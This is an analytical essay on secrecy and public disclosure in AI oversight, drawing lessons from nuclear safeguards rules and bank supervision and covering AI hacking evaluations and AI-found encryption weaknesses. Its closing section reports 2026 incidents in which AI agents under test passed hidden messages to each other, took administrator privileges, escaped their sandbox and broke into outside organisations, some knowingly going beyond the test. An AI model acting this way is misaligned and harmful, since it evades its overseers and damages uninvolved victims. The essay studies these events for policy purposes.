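AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other kind was a cyber range, a practice network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates industrial control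 systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts, so the test barely measured its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no security staff responding to attacks and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but they could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. They advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs. The post contained no attack code and named no unpatched flaw.

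Outsiders used this information quickly. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), treated it as independent support for Anthropic's claims about the model. He also passed on Drew Breunig's point that defenders may have to spend more on searching for flaws than attackers do, because Mythos kept improving as the testers let it process more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Attackers could apply the same lesson to their own budgets, but defenders needed it more because many had not yet planned to spend anything.

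Publishing regularly also let people see how fast models were improving. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. A network operator who followed these posts would have known by mid-May that the previous month's failure was no longer reassuring.

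In June, Executive Order 14409 classified the United States' own test of hacking ability. If American officials gave Mythos that test, outsiders would not see the score, the pass mark or a list of limits like AISI's, and they could not tell whether the test was any good. Classification would let testers use real weaknesses in military or power systems and would keep developers from training their models on the questions. Both advantages come from hiding the tasks, so officials could keep every task secret and still publish a score and explain what it means.

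Any harm from AISI's report would be hard to detect, since an attacker who learned something from it would have no reason to say so. The harm was probably small. Anthropic had already announced that the model was unusually good at hacking and had restricted access to it, and the report gave criminals neither the model nor an attack to copy. The main risk was that it would encourage them to try similar methods with weaker models they already had.

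### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption posed a harder case for developers and governments. It protects bank payments, messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

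Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the NSA and CAISI since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies said they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. One fear was that China would steal the work.

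The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The notice mentioned "recent discoveries" by AI companies without describing them. Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, is a blog post that includes part of the notice and collects reactions to it. That night, eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, published a joint statement urging everyone to switch as soon as possible.

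The official messages were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA described a "significant threat" in its notice, while three federal bodies said in a statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The two messages are at least partly compatible, because the NSA was describing the discoveries together with quantum computers and warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, a threat that can be serious without being immediate. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers expected the attacks to improve, so the lack of an immediate threat did not make it safe to wait.

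No one officially named the weakened kind of encryption either. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government had briefed his company on something but he could not give all the details. He then told people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", the two methods that secure most of the web, was affected. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, and its price fell sharply after the announcement. In their statement three days later, the companies still did not say whether the weaknesses affected Bitcoin.

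Anthropic and OpenAI have announced the discoveries but are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

This was probably the right choice for the method. A fix exists, but almost everyone who runs a computer system has to install it, so no private warning could reach all the people who need one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that installing the fix everywhere takes 36 months and that attackers who have the full method need one month to use it. Publishing everything would leave people exposed for 35 months. If the developer says nothing, attackers might still find the weakness themselves. Suppose the chance of that is 80%, which is plausible when two companies have just found it separately, and that defenders would take a year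 to notice. The expected exposure is then 0.8 × (12 + 36), or about 38 months. A warning without the method lets defenders start the 36 months of work immediately, while attackers still have to work out the method. If that takes them 24 months, people are exposed for 12. The warning therefore leaves people exposed for much less time than the other two choices, unless it makes the method very easy to guess.

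Being vague about which systems are affected is harder to justify. A company with limited staff needs to know what to replace first. Attackers would presumably start with RSA and elliptic curves anyway, because they are the most widely used methods. Naming the affected family would have helped defenders much more than it helped the best attackers, although even a small clue might matter to a government with excellent mathematicians.

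Withholding the dates reduces accountability. If the first report reached officials in July, they waited about five months before warning the public. They may have had good reasons, such as giving Cloudflare and others time to prepare, but outsiders can't judge the delay without knowing when it began. A date might hint at which model made the discovery, which is some reason to keep it secret, but only until people have replaced the old encryption.

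### The NSA's request for a first look

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The agency was also considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and limits on what commercial customers can do with the models. The story relied on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

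The same sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters credited The Information with first reporting OpenAI's pause and the New York Times with first reporting that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was protecting the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026). The denial was general, and several news organisations had described the pauses. It is quite possible that the NSA asked for a pause and does not regard this as slowing down technology.

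A first look is useful because the NSA employs many of the people best able to judge a code-breaking result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make decisions about "who sees what when". But the NSA might want to exploit a weakness itself. It seems to have resisted that temptation here, as VandeHei reports that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. One good decision does not show what it would do with a weakness that only it knew how to exploit, so a rule requiring a first look would be safer if it also set a deadline for warning the public.

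Attackers might get the knowledge even if developers keep it secret. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. A 90-day lead would be useful to someone who could finish a repair in that time, but nobody can here. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move all their own systems. Secrecy alone therefore cannot protect people for long enough, and a pause in research might leave defenders knowing less than their opponents.

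The clearance rule would add another problem because American AI companies employ many foreign experts. The other source told Reuters that the government might classify some cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

### How nuclear plants protect security details

The law on nuclear plants shows how a government can hide particular details from attackers and still tell the public how well the system works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, protects a category called safeguards information. It is unclassified, but disclosing it without authorisation is illegal.

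The category comes from section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1980. The section covers the detailed security measures of a particular plant or company, its detailed procedures for keeping track of the most sensitive nuclear material, and the location of certain vital equipment. This information qualifies only if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to significantly harm public safety or national security by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. The NRC must apply "the minimum restrictions needed". When it makes a new rule, it has to tell Congress what information it wants to withhold, why disclosure would be dangerous, and what alternatives it could have adopted. People can challenge its decisions in court, and the section does not allow anyone to withhold information from the authorised committees of Congress.

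eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, the text of the NRC's main regulation, fills in the details. The protected material includes a plant's full security plan, the layout of its alarms, guards' patrol routes, lock combinations, and the size and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. Schedules for certain shipments lose their protection ten days after the last shipment in a series. The statute never allows the NRC to hide the routes and quantities of shipments of nuclear waste.

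To see safeguards information, a person normally needs a work-related reason (a "need to know") and must pass an FBI criminal record check. A background check, or another method the NRC approves, must also show that the person is trustworthy and reliable. Participants in an NRC hearing can apply for access too. If they are refused for lacking a need to know and dispute the refusal, the official presiding over the hearing decides. Each document must show who decided that it was safeguards information and when. Holders must lock the information away when it is unattended, and may work on it only on computers that unauthorised people cannot reach through a network. Anyone who discloses it unlawfully can face civil penalties and criminal prosecution, whether or not they work for a licensed company.

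Under the rules, inspectors' reports must not reveal a weakness that the plant has not corrected. Once the plant has corrected it, officials can consider releasing the details, but they must consider the effect on other plants with similar security systems. The NRC must remove the protection from any document that no longer meets the test.

The NRC sends Congress an annual report, in classified and unclassified versions, on every exercise that tests a plant's response to an attack, as it explained when it sent its report for 2018. The public version combines the results of the inspections. The latest, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covers 2025. In 2023 inspectors carried out 184 security inspections, 18 of which included a simulated attack, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings*.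 In an earlier report, the NRC counted 138 findings from 242 inspections and put all but two in the lowest categories of seriousness. The trade publication RadWaste Monitor noted that the NRC did not release specifics about what had gone wrong.

A reader can learn from this how often inspectors check plants, how often they find problems and roughly how serious those problems are, but not which door at which plant has a broken alarm. That is a reasonable division, although people who live near a plant might fairly want to know whether either of the two serious findings was about that plant.

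### What would work for AI

Some of an AI company's information closely resembles a nuclear plant's security plan. Details of how it guards its model weights, which staff can reach them and how its monitoring systems are laid out concern one organisation and are useful to few people except its own guards and someone planning a theft. A law modelled on section 147 would suit this information well. It would also keep less information secret than the American state laws do. California exempts whole incident reports from disclosure indefinitely, whereas the nuclear rules protect only the dangerous parts of an inspection report and require officials to release what is no longer dangerous. Under the nuclear test, a company could not keep a fact secret merely because it was embarrassing or useful to a competitor, though another law might still protect a trade secret.

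The rule about uncorrected weaknesses would also work for AI. But a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, so a regulator would have to check whether other companies had fixed the problem before it released the details. The NRC already asks a similar question about plants with similar systems. AI regulators could also copy the NRC's public statistics by publishing how many tests they ran, how many serious weaknesses they found and how many the companies had fixed. Readers might guess which company a number referred to, but the number would rarely help anyone attack that company.

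The nuclear approach to secrecy does not work for an AI model's abilities. Nobody can work out a plant's alarm layout from physics, so it stays secret if the people who know it keep quiet. But another company can independently discover a new way to attack encryption or break into networks, and the threat of prosecution in the United States will not stop a foreign company. Section 147 protects detailed facts about particular plants and materials, and was never meant for knowledge that others can discover for themselves.

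The need-to-know rule also fails when a model can break into ordinary company networks. A nuclear plant's defenders are its guards, the local police and a few officials, and the government can check all of them. The defenders against such a model include hospitals, schools and small businesses, and a rule that lets only approved people learn about the danger would leave most of them unprepared. They need to know that the model exists, what it can do and what they should fix first. They don't need the prompts or the attack code. At least until other people rediscover those, officials could protect them in much the same way as a plant's lock combinations.

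## Does confidentiality make firms more candid? The example of bank supervision

Some supporters of confidential disclosure, including the Frontier Model Forum, argue that companies will admit more in private, whether or not publication would help attackers. American bank supervision has long depended on the same idea. Examiners inspect, criticise and grade banks, and the public sees almost none of it.

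### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Confidentiality can affect what a firm finds out as well as what it admits. In an invented example, a safety test costs a firm 1 (say, $1 million). It has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and fixing the flaw saves the firm 10. If the result stays confidential, testing is worth

0.2 × 10 − 1 = +1

to the firm, so it runs the test. Now suppose the firm has to publish any flaw it finds, and that lawsuits and lost customers then cost it 12. Testing is worth

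0.2 × (10 − 12) − 1 = −1.4

and the firm prefers not to look. The firms in the earlier model of silence hid bad results, but this firm makes sure it never has one.

Testing is worthwhile for the firm if publication costs it less than 5. If publication costs D, testing is worth 0.2 × (10 − D) − 1, which is zero when D = 5. Letting the firm fix the flaw before publication might therefore be enough to make testing worthwhile. If that cut the cost from 12 to 4, testing would be worth +0.2.

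A law can also make the test compulsory. The firm then loses 1.4, but it finds the flaw if there is one. The fine must exceed 2.8 to deter firms from skipping the test if the regulator catches half of those that do.

A firm that is required to test can still choose how thoroughly to do it. Suppose a careless test costs 0.5 and has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw. If the firm must publish the results, the careless test is worth 0.05 × (10 − 12) − 0.5 = −0.6, which is better for the firm than the −1.4 from a thorough test. If results are confidential, the careless test is worth 0 and the thorough one +1, so the firm chooses the thorough one. If testing and publication are both compulsory, someone outside the firm therefore needs to check the quality of the tests or run them.

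This argument assumes that the firm itself gains from fixing a flaw. If a flaw in an AI model mostly endangers other people, fixing it might save the firm 3 and everyone else 7. A confidential test is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4 to the firm, so the firm won't look for the flaw, even though confidentiality removes one reason not to.

### What bank examiners keep secret

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). What they learn and conclude is called confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020) covers examination reports, letters between examiners and banks, and anything derived from them. It also covers any part of a document that would reveal such information, whoever holds the document.

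Under bank supervision rules, the copies of business documents that a bank gives examiners are confidential, but the copies that stay in its files are not. In a proposal to revise its rules, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan, which is ordinary business information on the bank's computer but confidential in the copy the OCC receives. A bank therefore can't make a fact secret everywhere by telling its regulator.

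The Federal Reserve treats supervisory information as its own property, even when a bank holds it. The bank may show it to its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, among others, but needs written permission from the Federal Reserve's general counsel to publish it. The legal basis for these restrictions is weaker than they suggest. According to Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special*, a criminal statute forbids examiners to disclose their results, but no federal statute explicitly forbids anyone else to do so. The claim of ownership comes from a regulation that the banking agencies wrote in the late 1960s.

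Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold anything "contained in or related to" reports on a bank's examination, operation or condition. It also covers the regulator's own conclusions, whereas Exemption 4 may not protect CAISI's own findings about an AI model.

The secrecy extends to court, where regulators can invoke a bank examination privilege to resist handing over supervisory documents. The OCC maintains that only it, not the bank, can waive the privilege. A person who wants the Federal Reserve's information for a lawsuit must show a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality and explain why no other source will do. A banker who is subpoenaed for the information must refuse to reveal it unless the Federal Reserve agrees, or a federal court orders it after giving the Federal Reserve a chance to object.

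Examiners also grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) under a system called CAMELS, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* lists these ratings among the facts the public cannot see, along with "matters requiring attention", formal findings that a bank must fix something. Final enforcement orders are generally public.

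### Candour or compulsion?

Bank examiners can read a bank's files, question its staff and punish it for refusing, so they don't depend on what it chooses to tell them. Dedicated teams of examiners follow large banks from year to year. When the three agencies tightened security in July 2026, they insisted on access to even highly sensitive information "at all times during an examination", according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026).

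Most government testers of AI, including AISI and CAISI, have no comparable power. The EU's AI Office comes closest.

This makes the banking example hard to interpret. If bankers are frank with examiners, that may be because the conversation is private, or because the examiners would find out anyway. Privacy probably matters most for things that aren't in the files, such as a manager's doubts about a forecast.

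Bank regulators are confident that confidentiality encourages candour. In announcing its proposal, the OCC called confidentiality "necessary for the candid information exchange" that supervision depends on (OCC (2026)). The proposal adds that examiners need privacy too, because they would hesitate to criticise a bank harshly if the criticism might drive away its customers. Both claims are plausible, but the agency supports them with its supervisory experience rather than measurements.

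Independent evidence is scarce, partly because supervisory records are secret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), which argues for publishing parts of the ratings, notes that little research exists on the costs and benefits of making more supervisory information public. In Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, a historian of bank supervision complains that the rules often protect records regardless of their age or historical value.

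The banks and regulators who vouch for confidential supervision also benefit from it. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in American Banker's *Leaks reignite debate over banks' confidential supervisory information* that both have incentives to keep supervision secret. Secrecy spares banks embarrassment and regulators questions about what they missed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

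Some of these records became public after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in 2023. The bank served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

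Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) completed a review of its own supervision and released many of the confidential documents, which it judged to be in the public interest. They show that examiners had known about serious problems for more than a year:

- In November 2021, they issued six findings about how SVB managed its liquidity.
- In May 2022, they told SVB that its risk management was "not effective".
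- In August 2022, they lowered its ratings for the first time since at least 2017.
- In November 2022, they told SVB that its models of interest rate risk were unreliable, and planned another downgrade.
- In February 2023, a briefing for the Federal Reserve's Board named SVB as an example of a large bank with "significant safety and soundness risks".

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action to address the bank's weak management, but SVB failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve concluded that its examiners had spent too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus.

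The documents offer mixed evidence about candour. One SVB director frankly told examiners in 2022 that controls always lag growth. That October, managers reported that they expected interest income to fall, after earlier predicting a rise. But they had also switched to less cautious assumptions in the bank's own stress tests, which masked some of the risk. Confidentiality may have helped examiners hear about problems, but it didn't get those problems fixed.

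It is harder to say that secrecy caused the failure. The Federal Reserve blamed four main factors: the bank's managers, examiners who underestimated the danger, slow follow-up, and weaker rules combined with less assertive supervision. Confidentiality was not one of them. Some of the most important facts were already public. The Congressional Research Service points out that banks' regular public filings had shown the unrealised losses on their securities. Outsiders could have worked out much of the danger from these filings, yet the run didn't start until March 2023.

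Publishing only the ratings might have reassured depositors, because examiners rated SVB's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 and gave its liquidity the top grade in May 2021. The individual findings would have been more useful. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) proposes publishing agreements that restrict a bank's expansion, as well as urgent findings that would be costly to fix or that threaten a bank's profits or survival.

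Secrecy did remove a source of pressure. SVB's board often treated examiners' findings as a compliance exercise. Because the findings were confidential, shareholders and large depositors could not ask why so many remained unresolved, and no one outside could ask the Federal Reserve why it was taking so long. Tarullo (2026) recalls that after SVB and two other large banks failed in spring 2023, members of Congress, banks' trade associations and the agencies themselves all placed considerable blame on supervision.

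SVB was not an isolated case. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time. The Federal Reserve acknowledged this finding in its SVB review. But a bank that quietly fixes a problem after a private warning doesn't appear in a review of failures, so these cases can't show how often confidential supervision works.

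The Federal Reserve has since started another review, by an outside firm, to examine the failures more independently (Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) called the review possible government waste because at least three official reviews had already covered SVB, and said the firm had reportedly asked for two extensions.

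### The fear of a bank run

The OCC's other argument for secrecy is that bad news can destroy a bank. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so even a healthy one can fail if enough customers withdraw their money at once. Publishing a critical examination could therefore cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent.

SVB shows how fast this can happen. Withdrawals on 9 March, plus those the bank expected the next day, came to about 85% of its deposits. In 2008, Wachovia, another large American bank, lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days.

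Some evidence suggests that disclosure is less dangerous than regulators fear. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* quotes a study of an earlier banking crisis, which found that better disclosure at troubled American banks "was not destabilizing" and helped investors put pressure on those banks. That crisis came before social media, which helped SVB's customers act together, so the result may not hold today.

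This argument doesn't carry over well to AI. If customers leave an AI company after reading a bad test result, the company loses money, but its model doesn't become more dangerous. An AI developer can argue that publication would help attackers, but that is a reason to withhold only the details that would help them.

### Publishing stress tests

Regulators already publish some bad news about named banks. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. It published the first results in 2009, during a financial crisis, and named ten of 19 large banking groups as needing more capital.

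Stress tests depend less on candour than ordinary examinations do. The Federal Reserve applies its own models and the same scenario to data that banks must provide, so a bank can't avoid a bad result by not looking for problems. The equivalent in the invented example is compulsory testing by somebody other than the firm. Even if examiners need privacy for frank conversations with bankers, that is little reason to keep stress test results confidential.

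More than 15 years of published stress tests suggest that regulators can release unflattering results about particular banks without regularly causing runs. They don't show that regulators could safely publish everything, because an estimated loss in a hypothetical recession is less alarming than a report that a bank's managers currently can't measure its risks.

SVB's failure is weak evidence about whether published tests work, because SVB had not yet taken one. The Federal Reserve had loosened its rules in 2019, and with the long transition periods, SVB would not have taken its first official stress test until 2024.

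In November 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to disclose its stress test methods as well as the results. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invites public comment on the models and scenarios. Outside experts could then find mistakes in the models. But a bank that knows exactly how the Federal Reserve calculates losses could choose investments that do well in the test without being safer. AI testers face the same problem when developers can train a model on the test questions.

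### The 2025 breach of the OCC

Confidential information is safe only if the government can protect it. On 8 April 2025, the OCC (2025) told Congress about a major breach of its email. The agency had noticed unusual activity on 11 February and confirmed the next day that someone had gained unauthorised access.

The hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). S&P Global dated the breach from May 2023 to February 2025, when Microsoft alerted the agency. The OCC supervises more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, so one insecure email system put many firms' information at risk. In a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April, the OCC (2025) said it was still determining how much highly sensitive information about banks' finances the hackers had accessed.

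JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. This is better evidence about candour than the regulators' assurances, because it shows what banks did when they stopped trusting the channel. But it only modestly supports the claim that firms need secrecy to be honest. The banks were worried about the security of their own networks, and the OCC could still examine the banks. They could also still send information on paper or flash drives, though less efficiently.

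In July 2026 the three agencies agreed on a safer method, in which examiners may review highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, a guide for financial firms, adds two other options: examiners can use a system the firm controls, or the firm can share its screen.

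The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours of discovering a significant breach of supervisory information, unless the law prevents it. Pape (2026) notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report their own serious breaches to regulators.

### The reforms of 2026

In its August 2026 proposal, the OCC concedes that its confidentiality rules go too far and hinder accountability by withholding information the public needs to understand how the agency supervises banks. The rules also make banks reluctant to decide for themselves what they may share, or even to ask permission.

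The proposal would let banks share supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, under conditions that vary with the recipient. For example, a bank could show it to a company negotiating a merger or to a candidate for a senior executive job, if the recipient agreed to keep it confidential. The OCC would claim ownership only of information it holds or whose further disclosure it restricts. It would also remove a reference to criminal penalties, partly because the reference discouraged lawful sharing.

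Most of these changes would help banks and their business partners. The public would mainly gain access to old records. If somebody requested a document at least 25 years old, the OCC would release it unless an exemption applied and there was good cause to withhold it. The agency reasons that by then most of the people involved have left, the criticisms no longer apply and competitors can learn little from the document. Comments on the proposal closed on 5 October.

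The FDIC made its own proposal in June. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, the agency would weigh eight factors, including the recipient's purpose and the risk to financial stability, when deciding whether there was good cause to disclose information.

In August, the OCC and FDIC also finalized rules that direct examiners to focus more narrowly on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners who can raise fewer concerns may learn less, even if banks are candid. At SVB, weak management was one of the earliest warnings.

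### What AI regulators could borrow

The legal protection the Frontier Model Forum wants resembles the secrecy banks enjoy. O'Brien and colleagues' plan is closer to bank supervision as a whole, because it adds compulsory reports and checks on them. New York has put its AI office in the department that supervises the state's banks, although the RAISE Act relies mainly on companies' own reports. Copying the secrecy without the examiners' powers would leave out regulators' means of checking what firms tell them.

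Regulators could also make confidentiality depend on repairs. The Comptroller of the Currency may disclose an examination if a national bank's response is unsatisfactory, according to Banking Perspectives. An AI regulator with a similar power could give a developer a deadline to fix a serious flaw. If the developer missed the deadline, the regulator could publish a warning that left out the details an attacker would need. In the invented example, a firm that fixed the flaw it found would still gain from testing, while one that ignored a known flaw would risk losing 12. A firm that expected to ignore its flaws would avoid looking for them, so the regulator would also need the power to test. It would need a deadline of its own as well, since the examiners at SVB were slow too.

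AI companies could let officials read their most sensitive documents on company premises, as banks now do. The Illinois audit law already allows a company to require its auditor to read such documents on site. On-site reading would reduce the damage from a breach like the OCC's, but officials would still need to keep enough notes to show later what they knew.

The OCC's case for releasing old records supports a much shorter delay for AI. Developers replace their models within months, so criticism of a particular model goes out of date far sooner than criticism of a bank. Some details, such as an attack that still works on newer models, would have to stay secret longer. For most of a regulator's correspondence with a developer, a delay of two or three years would probably protect candour about as well as 25 years does for banks.

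## Who learned of the 2026 AI security incidents, and how

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to attack real organisations. The public usually learned of these break-ins from a victim, a reporter or the company itself, whereas bank examiners often know about a bank's troubles long before the public does.

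### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The 16 July date in the list below comes from *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a notice from Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data. The other dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published in late August.

- **5 July:** OpenAI's staff discover that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have taken administrator-level control of a service in its research systems. They make repairs and resume hacking tests two days later.
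- **11–13 July:** Agents that have reached the internet break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack. It has told law enforcement but doesn't know whose model was responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** An alarm leads OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems.
- **20 July:** After comparing evidence with Hugging Face, OpenAI realises that its agents were probably the attackers.
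- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

The public therefore knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. OpenAI published within about a day of finding out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date for that communication. Going by the published dates, the victim was the first to tell officials about the attack.

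Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California's attorney general, who later sued the company, says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The dates suggest that each account is partly right. OpenAI's own alarm led it to the odd activity, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect that activity with the attack. The public notice probably helped too, because by then OpenAI's staff knew that Hugging Face was investigating a break-in.

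### What the first statement left out

OpenAI described its findings of 21 July as preliminary, and explained how the break-in had happened but did not mention the compromise its staff had found on 5 July. Experts soon asked for more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, as saying OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. Fortune (2026) reported that a week after the announcement, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. In one of these points, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests.

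The warning signs came out on 5 August, when OpenAI researchers described them in a talk at a security conference, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Agents in separate tests had been leaving each other messages since May without OpenAI realising. On 4 July they caused an outage, which alerted the company that they had gained administrator privileges. OpenAI revoked the privileges, repaired the system and continued training the models. Within days the agents had found another way to exchange messages, and they then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Records of their reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test but continued anyway.

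By 5 August it was clear that OpenAI had seen a serious failure a week before the attack and had carried on, though a reader of the July statement could reasonably have thought that the attack came without warning. OpenAI's technical report added that there were even earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission, and on 27 June, staff investigated an alarm and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says in the report that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages, and concedes that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

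OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at OpenAI's premises investigating events between 26 June and 13 July. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI responded properly. Their report can't establish what managers knew in May or why testing continued.

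In September, outside researchers including Sydney Von Arx discovered that OpenAI's agents had been communicating through public wikis (Willison, 2026). The same month, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. The two discoveries may concern the same activity. OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki use or the hijacking, even after publishing a long report on its agents' behaviour.

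### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations and its testing partner on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

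Anthropic took a week from starting its search to publishing the results, but the earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the search began. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to *The State of AI*, so they could not have warned anybody either. The incidents were also rare enough to miss. Anthropic found a problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The damage seems to have been limited, although the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that one of the models put malicious code into a software repository and tried to access money without authorisation.

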